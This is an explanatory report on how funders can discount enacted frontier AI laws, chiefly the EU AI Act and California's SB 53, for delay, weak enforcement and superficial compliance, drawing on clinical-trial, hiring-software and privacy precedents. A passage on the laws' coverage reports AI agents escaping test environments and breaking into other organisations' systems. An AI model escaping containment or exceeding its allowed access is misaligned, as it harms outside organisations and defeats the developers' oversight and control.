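# Discounting enacted AI rules for weak enforcement and compliance

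## What separates an AI law on paper from a change in what developers do?

Governments have begun to pass laws on the most capable AI models, and research groups, charities and their funders have spent money trying to get such laws passed. Passing a law does not by itself change how developers build or test models. A legislature can postpone the law, a regulator can fail to enforce it, and a company can publish the required document and carry on as before. Discounting an enacted rule means estimating how much of its intended effect will remain after delay, weak enforcement and superficial compliance.

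Suppose a funder paid for two years of research on testing AI models for dangerous capabilities, legislators drew on that research, and an AI law passed. The funder now wants to compare this grant with others. It is hard to know how much the grant helped the law to pass, but even if the funder credits the grant with a tenth of the law's effect, it still has to estimate how large that effect is. The funder will overvalue the grant if it assumes that every developer will fully obey the law. It could just as easily make the opposite mistake and conclude that the law has no effect because no regulator has fined anybody. The funder needs an enforcement discount, a factor between 0 and 1 that turns the value of a fully obeyed rule into the value expected in practice.

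### Law in books and law in action

Lawyers have had a name for this gap since 1910, when the American jurist Roscoe Pound published an article called "Law in Books and Law in Action". It opens with a scene from Mark Twain in which Tom Sawyer and Huck Finn want to dig their friend Jim out of a locked cabin. Tom has read that prisoners always dig with knives, so the boys use knives until about midnight, but they get blisters and make little progress. Tom then throws his knife away and asks Huck for a knife. Huck eventually works out that Tom means a pickaxe and gives him one, which Tom takes without comment.

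Pound thought that lawyers had often insisted on the formal rule while using a more practical method. According to Decoux's *Le droit des livres et le droit en pratique*, which introduces and translates Pound's article for French readers, the causes were legal thinking that had cut itself off from other sciences, legislation that was too rigid, and slow, expensive administration. Pound was writing mainly about courts. AI rules are put into practice mostly by regulators and developers' own staff, and the complaint about slow administration applies to them most directly. But practice can also improve on the text, so a gap between the two does not prove that a rule has failed.

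### The two laws

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates many kinds of AI system, but the rules that matter most to frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable models) are those for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform many different tasks. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that every GPAI provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, and that providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission's AI Office enforces these duties and can demand information, evaluate a model, fine a company up to 3%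 of its global annual turnover or have a model withdrawn.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. All of these developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, which sets out how they assess and limit severe risks, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. Only the Attorney General can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online database of AI policy documents.

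### From enactment to behaviour

The funder can credit either law with changing a developer's practice only if six conditions hold. The rule must be enacted, still apply when the relevant model appears, and cover that model and its developer. The developer must obey the rule in form and in substance, and obeying must lead it to do something that would not have happened anyway. AI policy already has examples of problems with each of these conditions.

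Enactment is the formal adoption of a rule, whether or not the rule yet applies. California's legislature passed a stricter frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). More often, a bill passes in a weaker form. New York's legislature approved independent audits of AI developers in its RAISE Act, but negotiators later removed the requirement after heavy industry involvement, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). California legislators also weakened SB 53 before it passed. Among other changes, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. A funder whose grantee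 argued for the larger penalty has to value the law as enacted.

Delays can also keep a law from changing what developers do. The AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed most of them to December 2027 and those for systems inside regulated products to August 2028. A screening tool sold in early 2027 will therefore not have to meet the high-risk requirements.

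A legal duty can apply before regulators can enforce it. The duties for new GPAI models had applied since August 2025, but the AI Office had no power to enforce them for the first year, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The European Commission reports that during that year its officials received information from providers, held technical talks with them about their risk assessments, and saw most of the relevant companies sign the GPAI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that providers can use to show they meet their duties. This shows that regulators and companies were dealing with each other under the Act well before anyone could impose a fine. However, it is the Commission's account of its own work, and it does not establish that any company tested a model differently as a result.

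Coverage is the share of risky activity, and of developers, that a rule's definitions and thresholds reach. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. It is not yet settled whether the AI Act covers models that are still in testing. Some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls this a broad reading and a likely cause of the first court fights. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) supports the Commission's side, arguing that even models a company never releases may fall under the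 Act. The Act also exempts research, though people familiar with the case suggested in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. How these questions are resolved will determine whether the Act reaches one of the riskier things that developers do.

California's law also has limits. A company below the $500 million threshold that trains a frontier model has to publish only a short factual report about it, not a safety framework. The legislators acknowledged in their findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be necessary. The incident rules are also narrow, since loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an agent broke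 into another firm's servers but hurt nobody and did modest damage, the incident would probably go unreported, unless the agent had also deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe.

Formal compliance means doing what the text requires, such as publishing a document, and developers can fail to do even this. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act a más de 30* (2026) reports that some of them concerned copyright and transparency, and that these went especially to providers that had neither joined the Office's voluntary talks nor published the summary of training content. The source is a Spanish technology blog, which is thin support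 for that last detail. Such failures are at least easy to check by looking for the summary on the company's website.

Substantive compliance means doing what legislators intended the rule to achieve, such as testing a model and acting on the result. It is much harder to observe from outside. Developers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had done so. Yet she also said that the Commission lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports. Even with the companies' reports, the Commission did not know how many incidents there had been or which had happened in Europe. Bad faith is one possible reason, but Virkkunen's own explanation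 was that the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing, in which case they cannot report it.

Under SB 53, a large developer can comply with the law without changing much of what it does. It must follow its own safety framework, and the state can penalise it for failing to, which goes well beyond a duty to publish. But the developer writes the framework. The statute lists the topics to cover, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, and lets the developer set those thresholds. A developer that sets undemanding thresholds and keeps to them has complied in full. The legislature came close to admitting this when it wrote that collective safety would depend in part on developers taking due care.

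A law's effect is only the substantive compliance beyond the baseline, which is what developers would have done had the rule not been enacted. In the text of SB 53, legislators acknowledged that major developers already made a practice of writing and publishing safety frameworks, though they said not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. So a funder who sees a framework on a large developer's website in 2026 cannot assume that SB 53 is the reason it exists. The law may deserve credit for a fuller framework, for one from a company that had none, or for one that a company would otherwise have dropped. The last case is possible because the baseline is a guess about later years without the law, and can be lower than what companies were doing on the day it passed. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, warns in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory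 Processes Around the World* (2014) that isolating the effect of a particular regulatory procedure takes careful research, because an outcome can change for other reasons.

### Putting a number on it

An expected-value model multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. Suppose that a rule on testing would be worth 100 points of reduced risk if every developer obeyed it in substance and none would have run the tests otherwise. The funder gives that outcome a 30% chance. It gives a 40% chance to a partial result worth 25 points, and a 30% chance to no additional change at all. With these invented figures the two calculations are:

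Full obedience assumed: 1.0 × 100 = 100 points
Three outcomes weighed: (0.3 × 100) + (0.4 × 25) + (0.3 × 0) = 40 points

The enforcement discount in this case is 0.4, so a grant that earned a tenth of the credit is worth 4 points, rather than the 10 or 0 that the two careless answers gave. If partial compliance is worth 50 points instead of 25, the total rises from 40 to 50 even though the odds stay the same. The funder therefore gains little from asking whether the law "works" and more from asking what partial compliance would look like and what it would be worth. The odds come from multiplying the chances of getting through each of the steps above. A rule with a four-in-five chance at each of the five steps after enactment gets through all of them only about a third of the time.

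### Why counting laws does not measure effect

Public trackers of AI legislation are not a substitute for checking all six steps. Stanford University's AI Index counts AI-related laws by country, and databases such as AGORA collect the texts. AGORA's entry for SB 53 gives the dates of proposal and enactment, a summary, some thematic labels and the statute, all of which would be the same if no developer had ever published a framework. That is fine for a catalogue, but a reader who uses the number of entries to measure how well a place governs AI is checking only the first step and assuming the other five.

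A count also gives every law the same weight. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois that all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A tally would count the three equally, although Illinois requires annual audits by outsiders, a provision that New York's negotiators removed. A tally of AI-related acts would also go up by one for the AI Omnibus, even though its best-known effect was to delay the high-risk rules (it also bans AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual imagery). And it would miss action under laws that are not about AI. In January 2026, for example, the Commission used the Digital Services Act, a general law on online platforms, to open a formal investigation into X over sexually explicit images linked to its Grok tool.

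Environmental regulators have worked on better measures for longer. Mazur's *Outcome Performance Measures of Environmental Compliance Assurance*, a study of ten countries for the OECD, separates intermediate outcomes (improvements in how regulated firms behave) from final outcomes (the state of the environment). For AI, an intermediate measure might be the share of frontier models that outside experts test before release, or the number of days between an incident and its report. Final outcomes are harder to use for AI. An inspector can sample a river every month, but SB 53 concerns catastrophes that would each kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over a billion dollars of property. A year without one is weak evidence that the law prevented anything, so for these risks an evaluator has to rely mostly on what developers do.

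## When do firms obey rules that are rarely enforced?

Regulators have had less than a year to enforce either of the two main frontier AI laws, so predictions about whether developers will obey them have to rely on economic theory and evidence from other industries. The theory offers a simple test of when a firm benefits from obeying a rule. In other industries, many firms obey rules even when, by that test, they wouldn't benefit, and others ignore rules that carry large fines.

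### The deterrence condition

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker observed that "obedience to law is not taken for granted" and analysed offenders as people who weigh what they gain from an offence against what they expect to lose. A firm can make the same comparison. If it complies with a rule, it pays the cost of complying. If it does not, it saves that cost but runs some chance of a penalty, and it may also lose customers, staff or reputation. It therefore complies when:

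cost of complying < (chance of a penalty × size of the penalty) + other losses

Whether a firm obeys depends partly on how much it thinks disobeying would raise its chance of being punished, and its estimate may be far from the truth. A regulator that sometimes punishes obedient firms by mistake makes that increase smaller, which gives firms less reason to obey.

Take an invented developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion that would have to spend $20 million to comply with a rule on testing. Leaving the other losses aside for now, the break-even chance of a penalty is the cost of complying divided by the size of the penalty:

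EU AI Act: maximum fine of 3% × $50 billion = $1.5 billion; $20 million ÷ $1.5 billion = 1.3%
SB 53: maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation; $20 million ÷ $1 million = 2,000%

A developer that saw even a 1-in-70 chance of the full EU fine would save money by complying. But if it faced only a single penalty under California's SB 53, it would save a net $19 million by not complying, even if the penalty were certain.

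Both results depend heavily on the inputs. If the developer expected an EU fine of $30 million instead of the maximum, the break-even chance would rise from 1.3% to 67%. The break-even chance also rises with the cost of complying. A $20 million budget might cover staff and computing time, but a test that reveals a dangerous capability can also delay a launch. If a new model would bring in $5 billion a year, each week of delay costs about $96 million in revenue. A four-week delay alone would put the break-even chance at about 26%, even with the maximum fine. A developer can therefore have a strong financial reason to publish a testing policy but a weak one to act on the results.

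The calculation so far leaves out some large items. SB 53's $1 million limit applies to each violation, so a developer that broke the law in twenty separate ways could face $20 million if the state proved them all. The AI Office can also order a developer to withdraw a model, which could cost far more than a fine. For a model that earns $10 billion a year, a 1% chance of losing three months' sales is an expected loss of $25 million, which by itself exceeds the cost of complying.

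The threat of private lawsuits can encourage or discourage compliance. It gives developers a reason to follow their own safety frameworks, because someone suing over harm could point to a framework the developer had ignored. But it can also discourage firms from publishing information that could be used against them. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of a New York City law on hiring software, points out that employers who post the bias figures the law asks for may expose themselves to discrimination claims under other laws.

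A firm's own staff can also push it to comply. Engineers may refuse to ship a model they think nobody has tested properly, and lawyers tend to advise caution when a new rule is unclear. *Null Compliance* reviews research that includes cases of risk-averse firms obeying rules that might not apply to them, and auditors have a commercial interest in encouraging this. These pressures all count as "other losses" in the formula. For the invented developer facing one $1 million penalty, those losses would have to exceed $19 million before obeying the rule was cheaper than breaking it.

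### Why few fines can mean weakness or success

Many regulators treat fines as a late resort, so counting past fines may not give a good estimate of the chance of a penalty. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite explain the reasoning in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), where they describe enforcement as a pyramid. At the wide base, the regulator talks to firms and tries to persuade them to comply. If a firm does not respond, the regulator sends a warning and then imposes a fine. At the narrow top, it can take away the firm's licence or shut the firm down. When the firm starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

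Starting with dialogue takes few resources and avoids antagonising firms that were willing to obey but had misunderstood the rule or fallen behind. Persuasion will move reluctant firms only if they believe that the regulator can and will escalate. If that threat is convincing, the regulator may rarely have to carry it out.

A year without fines may mean that firms put things right when the regulator first contacted them, or that the regulator never looked. What happens to firms that ignore a warning is a better guide to enforcement than the number of fines. If the regulator knows who these firms are and moves most of them to the next enforcement step, few fines are a good sign. If hundreds of firms stay at the warning stage for years, the regulator is probably weak.

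Escalation can delay compliance even when it works. A firm that can count on a warning before any fine may wait for the warning before complying, and save money in the meantime. If the rule requires testing a model before release, the firm may have already released the model by the time it complies.

### Clinical trials: thousands of breaches and almost no penalties

Compliance with American law on clinical trials has been measured unusually well. The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA) requires the sponsors of many medical trials to post their results on a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of collecting the main data. A sponsor that doesn't can be fined more than $10,000 a day for each trial. Regulators took until 2017 to bring in a detailed rule that settled which trials the Act covers.

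DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, used data from the entire registry to identify every trial that the reporting rule covered and whose deadline had passed, excluding doubtful cases. By September 2019, sponsors had posted results for 64% of these 4,209 trials, including 41% on time. The researchers estimated that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the rule, could have collected over $4 billion in fines by then, but they found no record of any fine.

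Valuing the law as if every sponsor would obey it would have been a bad mistake, and so would expecting nothing from it because there were no fines. Reporting rose steeply as the one-year deadline approached, especially among companies. Results don't all become ready at exactly twelve months, so the deadline probably caused at least some sponsors to report sooner than they otherwise would have. The deadline mattered less once it had passed, and overdue company trials were more likely than other overdue trials to stay unreported.

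Compliance also varied greatly by sponsor. After DeVito and colleagues adjusted for other trial characteristics, the odds of reporting on time were about 12 times as high for the sponsors with the most registered trials as for those with the fewest. For example, if 10% of one group complied, about 57% of a group with 12 times the odds would comply. The odds for companies were about three times those for universities, charities and other sponsors outside government. The US government's own trials had the worst record, with 31% reported on time. The researchers suggest that experience and good internal procedures help, which fits the idea that large companies employ people whose job is to file these reports.

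Trials of one class of diabetes drugs give a rough idea of how often sponsors post results when the law doesn't require it. According to *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*, sponsors had posted results for 110 of the 124 trials that the FDAAA covered (89%) and for 177 of the 687 other trials that had passed the same stage (about 26%). The law can't explain the whole gap, because the two groups differ in other ways. For example, covered trials all have some link to the United States, and the law exempts the earliest phase of drug testing. Still, the 26% figure suggests that some of the sponsors who obeyed the law would have posted results without it.

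The FDA has since become more active, much as Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid would suggest. In 2018 an official told DeVito and colleagues that the agency's goal was voluntary compliance without legal action. According to King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026), the agency first sends a "pre-notice" asking the sponsor to correct the problem, then a formal notice. It can impose a fine only if the sponsor has still not acted 30 days later. By April 2026 the agency's website listed 232 recipients of pre-notices and 8 of formal notices. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports two more noncompliance letters in October, to Duchesnay and Addex.

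In March 2026 the FDA also sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials with results apparently missing. It calculated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the rule had no results on the registry. In 2019 the figure was 36%. That looks like a modest improvement, although the FDA used its own method, and both figures count late reports the same as punctual ones.

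These numbers allow a rough test of the deterrence condition. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* puts the maximum fine, which has risen with inflation, at $14,724 per study per day, or about $5.4 million for a year. The record of 8 formal notices among some 2,200 sponsors with missing results suggests that a sponsor's chance of receiving one is below 0.4%. Even if every formal notice led to a full year's fine, the expected penalty would be about $20,000, and a sponsor can escape it by posting the results within 30 days. Yet around 70% of covered trials have results. The threat of a fine can explain only a small part of that, so habit, professional norms, reputation and pressure from others must explain most of it. For example, the National Institutes of Health, which funds much academic research, has sent more than 300 letters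 of its own to institutions that appeared to be breaking the rules.

DeVito and colleagues concluded that weak enforcement was the likely reason for poor compliance. They may well be right, but their data could not show it, because they had found no sponsor that the FDA had fined and so could not compare fined sponsors with others.

### New York City's law on hiring software

Researchers could work out who was supposed to report clinical trials, but it was much harder to work out who had to comply with Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023. Under the law, an employer that uses certain software to screen job applicants must commission an independent audit for racial and gender bias every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the software. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

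For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices to applicants in the autumn of 2023. They spent up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. They found audits from 18 employers, notices from 13, and both from just 11. A year later, a crowd-sourced list had reached only 25 companies, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

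Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers had to publish anything, so this result can't be read as a compliance rate of 5%. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether its use of the software meets this test. Two companies could buy the same program, and only one of them would need an audit. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law or falls outside it, which is the problem the study's title refers to.

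Some audits may be missing because employers changed their behaviour in response to the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Another said that it used such software elsewhere but had chosen not to use it for jobs in New York, to comply with the law, which left no document for the students to find.

The published audits are hard to interpret too. Nearly all reported that the software selected the less favoured group at more than 80% of the rate of the most favoured one, a common rule-of-thumb threshold for spotting discrimination. Perhaps the software was fair, or perhaps employers with worse results kept them private. They would have had a financial reason to, because a full year of maximum daily fines comes to $547,500 and a discrimination case can cost far more. Local Law 144 also sets no limit on bias, so an employer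 could publish a terrible result, keep using the software and still fully comply with this particular law.

The city did little to find out more. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the law's first two years, which DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints. When the auditors made test complaints through the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department also checked the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. Timko and Schmidt note in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these companies came from published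 lists of employers that had posted audits. Both reviews therefore covered only employers that had made some effort, and the reviewers learned nothing about those that had posted no audit.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources were the reason it relied on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. With so few complaints reaching it, the department was in no position to know how widespread non-compliance was. (Timko and Schmidt's firm advises employers on these audits, so it would gain from stricter enforcement.)

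*States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (National Law Review, 2026), a law firm's summary, warned employers not to mistake quiet enforcement for low risk. Changes at the department responsible for New York City's hiring law soon supported the warning. It now has a new commissioner, a plan to add 71 posts to a staff of 450, and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026). In September 2026 it announced a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash. That case concerned delivery workers' pay and is not evidence that the department has started to enforce the hiring law, but it shows how quickly the chance of a penalty can change with a new mayor and a larger budget. A ten-year estimate of a law's effect should therefore not assume that enforcement will stay as it was in the first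 two years.

### What inspections and fines change

The trial rules and the hiring law were enforced against almost nobody, so they don't show what enforcement achieves. Better evidence comes from workplaces and paper mills.

California's workplace safety agency used to choose some firms in hazardous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but did not. The inspections reduced injury rates by about 9% and the cost of injuries by 26%. Because the agency chose at random, the result is unlikely to reflect differences in how careful the firms already were. Injury rates also measure substantive compliance more directly than a count of documents could.

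In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward used water pollution records from American pulp and paper mills to study the effect of fines. One additional fine reduced violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year. Almost all of the reduction came from the regulator's stronger reputation, which affected both the fined mill and others in the state. In terms of the deterrence condition, a single fine raised mill owners' estimates of the chance of a penalty throughout the state. A funder who counted only the effect on the fined mill would miss most of the benefit.

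The same study found that sanctions without a financial penalty had no detectable effect, which is a problem for the theory of responsive regulation. Warnings may still work when firms expect a fine to follow, but they are unlikely to have much effect if a regulator sends letters for years and never escalates.

### Privacy law: big fines that came late

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the closest precedent for the AI Act's penalties. The GDPR has applied since May 2018 and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. Many websites reacted before regulators had imposed any large fine. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, used by more than 27,000 websites. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the websites' use of these suppliers for EU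 visitors fell by 15%. The overall drop had disappeared by the end of the year, but it persisted for advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely.

An evaluator who measured compliance in June 2018 would have overestimated the lasting effect. First-year compliance with an AI law could also overstate the law's lasting effect if companies prepare carefully for the start date and relax when they see that nobody is checking.

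The largest fines took years to impose. In May 2023 Ireland's data protection regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for transferring European users' data to the United States, a little over 1% of the company's annual turnover and roughly a quarter of the maximum. For the invented developer with a turnover of $50 billion, a quarter of the AI Act's maximum would be $375 million, which raises the break-even chance of a penalty from 1.3% to 5.3%. A developer that expected to wait five years for the decision would give the fine even less weight.

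### Which cases resemble frontier AI?

A reference class is a set of similar past cases whose success rate serves as a starting estimate. The choice of class greatly affects the estimate here, since the compliance figures above range from 5% to almost 90%.

Only a few companies train the most capable models, and they are large and well known to regulators and journalists. In this respect they are much more like major drug companies than like the hundreds of employers in the Cornell study. Large sponsors had by far the best record of reporting trials. Drug companies also tend to complete the further studies that the FDA often requires, or agrees with them, when it approves a drug. RAPS's *Study*, a 2026 news report from a society of regulatory professionals, says that companies had completed these for nearly nine in ten of the drugs concerned. This record supports a fairly high starting estimate,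 perhaps 80% to 90%, for the chance that a frontier developer will eventually publish a document that the law clearly requires. The estimate may be somewhat too high, because a drug company needs the FDA's approval for its next product, whereas a developer can release a model in California or the EU without a licence.

The AI Act's basic duties apply to every provider of a GPAI model, including small companies that few people have heard of. The smallest trial sponsors are a better guide to how these companies will behave.

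Drug companies are also a poor guide to substantive compliance. Anyone can check the registry to see when a trial's results were due and whether they were posted, but no public list shows which tests an AI developer ought to have run or what it did about the results. The New York law is a closer match here, even though the employers it covers are very different from AI companies. Employers decided for themselves whether the law covered their software, much as SB 53 lets developers set the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous. When city officials did read the published audits, they missed most of the problems that the Comptroller's staff later found.

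The Californian workplace inspections are the best evidence here on whether enforcing rules makes people safer, and they reduced injuries by 9%. That is far below the publication rates of large drug companies, although those rates measure how many firms did what the law asked, not how much harm was prevented. A funder who applied the drug companies' 90% to the whole value of a testing rule would be assuming that a developer that publishes the required document has also made its model safer.

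## How far have AI laws been delayed or softened after adoption?

Legislators often set an AI law to start a year or more after they pass it, and developers don't have to comply until then. In the meantime, legislators can postpone, weaken or replace the law. The EU postponed part of its AI Act through an amendment that took effect six days before that part was due to start. Colorado replaced its AI law before it had applied. South Korea's law started on time, but the government put off investigations and fines for at least a year.

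### The AI Act's timetable

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start on different dates. The table draws on the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the AI Omnibus, and on Wilson Sonsini for the GPAI model dates.

| Date | What starts to apply | What the AI Omnibus changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as harmful manipulation; duty to train staff in using AI | Weakened the training duty, left the date alone |
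| 2 August 2025 | Duties for GPAI models released from this date on | Nothing |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Office powers to enforce the GPAI duties; duty to tell people about chatbots and deepfakes | Nothing |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | Added the ban |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale in August 2026 | Gave these systems four extra months |
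| 2 August 2027 | GPAI duties for models released before August 2025 | Nothing |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants | Moved the date from 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | Moved the date from 2 August 2027 |

The Omnibus delayed parts of the AI Act, but it did not move any of the dates for GPAI models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) pointed this out before legislators formally adopted the Omnibus, and it remained true of the final text. A funder of work on the most capable models should therefore not discount the GPAI duties for the Omnibus delay.

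The original Act does leave a gap in those duties, because it gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. According to *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, a modified version of an older model gets the same extra time if it was also on the market before 2 August 2025. If both versions came out later, neither gets extra time. The gap matters less for frontier developers than for others because they replace their models often. It mostly covers older models that people still use, and a funder can leave these out of the calculation until August 2027.

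### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules

The high-risk rules are written in general terms. For example, a provider must make its system accurate and robust, but the Act does not specify how accurate. European standards bodies were supposed to fill in the details with harmonised standards, technical documents that a company can follow to be presumed compliant. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* describes the standards' purpose as turning legal requirements into concrete processes. The standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities meant to supervise companies. The European Parliament and Council cited both delays as reasons for the postponement, and argued that keeping the August 2026 date would have raised companies' costs too much.

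The high-risk rules needed attention because standards were late, but the EU was also trying to cut regulation in general. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces the Omnibus to October 2024, when national leaders called for action on two reports about Europe's economy by Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi. A month later, in Budapest, the leaders called for a "simplification revolution" with far less paperwork for businesses. The Commission has since proposed ten simplification packages, on subjects from chemicals to defence. It also consulted companies and others about the AI Act during 2025 and reported that they had run into problems putting it into practice.

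The European Commission published its proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), on 19 November 2025. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that the high-risk rules would have applied to stand-alone systems six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, and to AI in products twelve months after. The latest possible dates were December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. In March 2026 the Parliament voted by 569 to 45 for fixed dates instead, so that companies could plan, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators then adopted the two latest dates, which gave companies certainty but meant that the rules could no longer start earlier if the standards arrived early.

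The Parliament approved the final text of the Omnibus on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Pisonero Hernández, in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, reports that the Greens and the Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail" and had no need to reopen the Act, while several groups on the right and the liberal Renew group thought the changes did not go far enough. The Omnibus appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, which Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* calls the very last minute.

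Supporters of the delay reasonably argue that a company can't do much with a rule if nobody has worked out what it requires. The company might produce some documents to be safe and leave its system unchanged. But the delay also means that people who apply for jobs or loans go without protection for longer because public bodies and standards committees missed their deadlines. The rules could be delayed again. Legislators told the Commission to have supporting measures ready in time to avoid this. Yet in October 2026 a legal consultant, Andres Ojaver, said that the common standards were still taking a long time and that member states were still setting up their authorities, according to Report's *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026).

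### What else the Omnibus changed

The Omnibus also weakened some duties permanently. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI; they only have to take steps to support staff learning, and the law sets no level that anyone must reach. Providers who conclude that their system poses little risk, even though it is used in a high-risk area such as hiring, must still enter it in a public EU database, but with less information than before. Fewer parts of products now count as high-risk, because AI that serves only convenience or efficiency is no longer a "safety component" unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Smaller companies can use simpler paperwork, and mid-sized ones face lower maximum fines.

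The effect of two other changes depends on what the Commission does next. The AI Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028. For other products, such as toys and lifts, the Commission must specify by August 2027 which AI Act duties can be dropped because product law already gives equal protection. If it does this carefully, coverage will hardly shrink. If it is late with the machinery rules, a robot arm could go on sale in late 2028 without having to meet either law's requirements for high-risk AI.

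The most prominent addition is the ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Pressure for the ban grew after a scandal over images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. It covers systems built for the purpose, such as "nudification" apps, and general image generators if users can predictably and repeatedly get such images from them and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times (2026). On the first day, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps on their services. It made these requests under the Digital Services Act, so they are not yet enforcement of the new ban.

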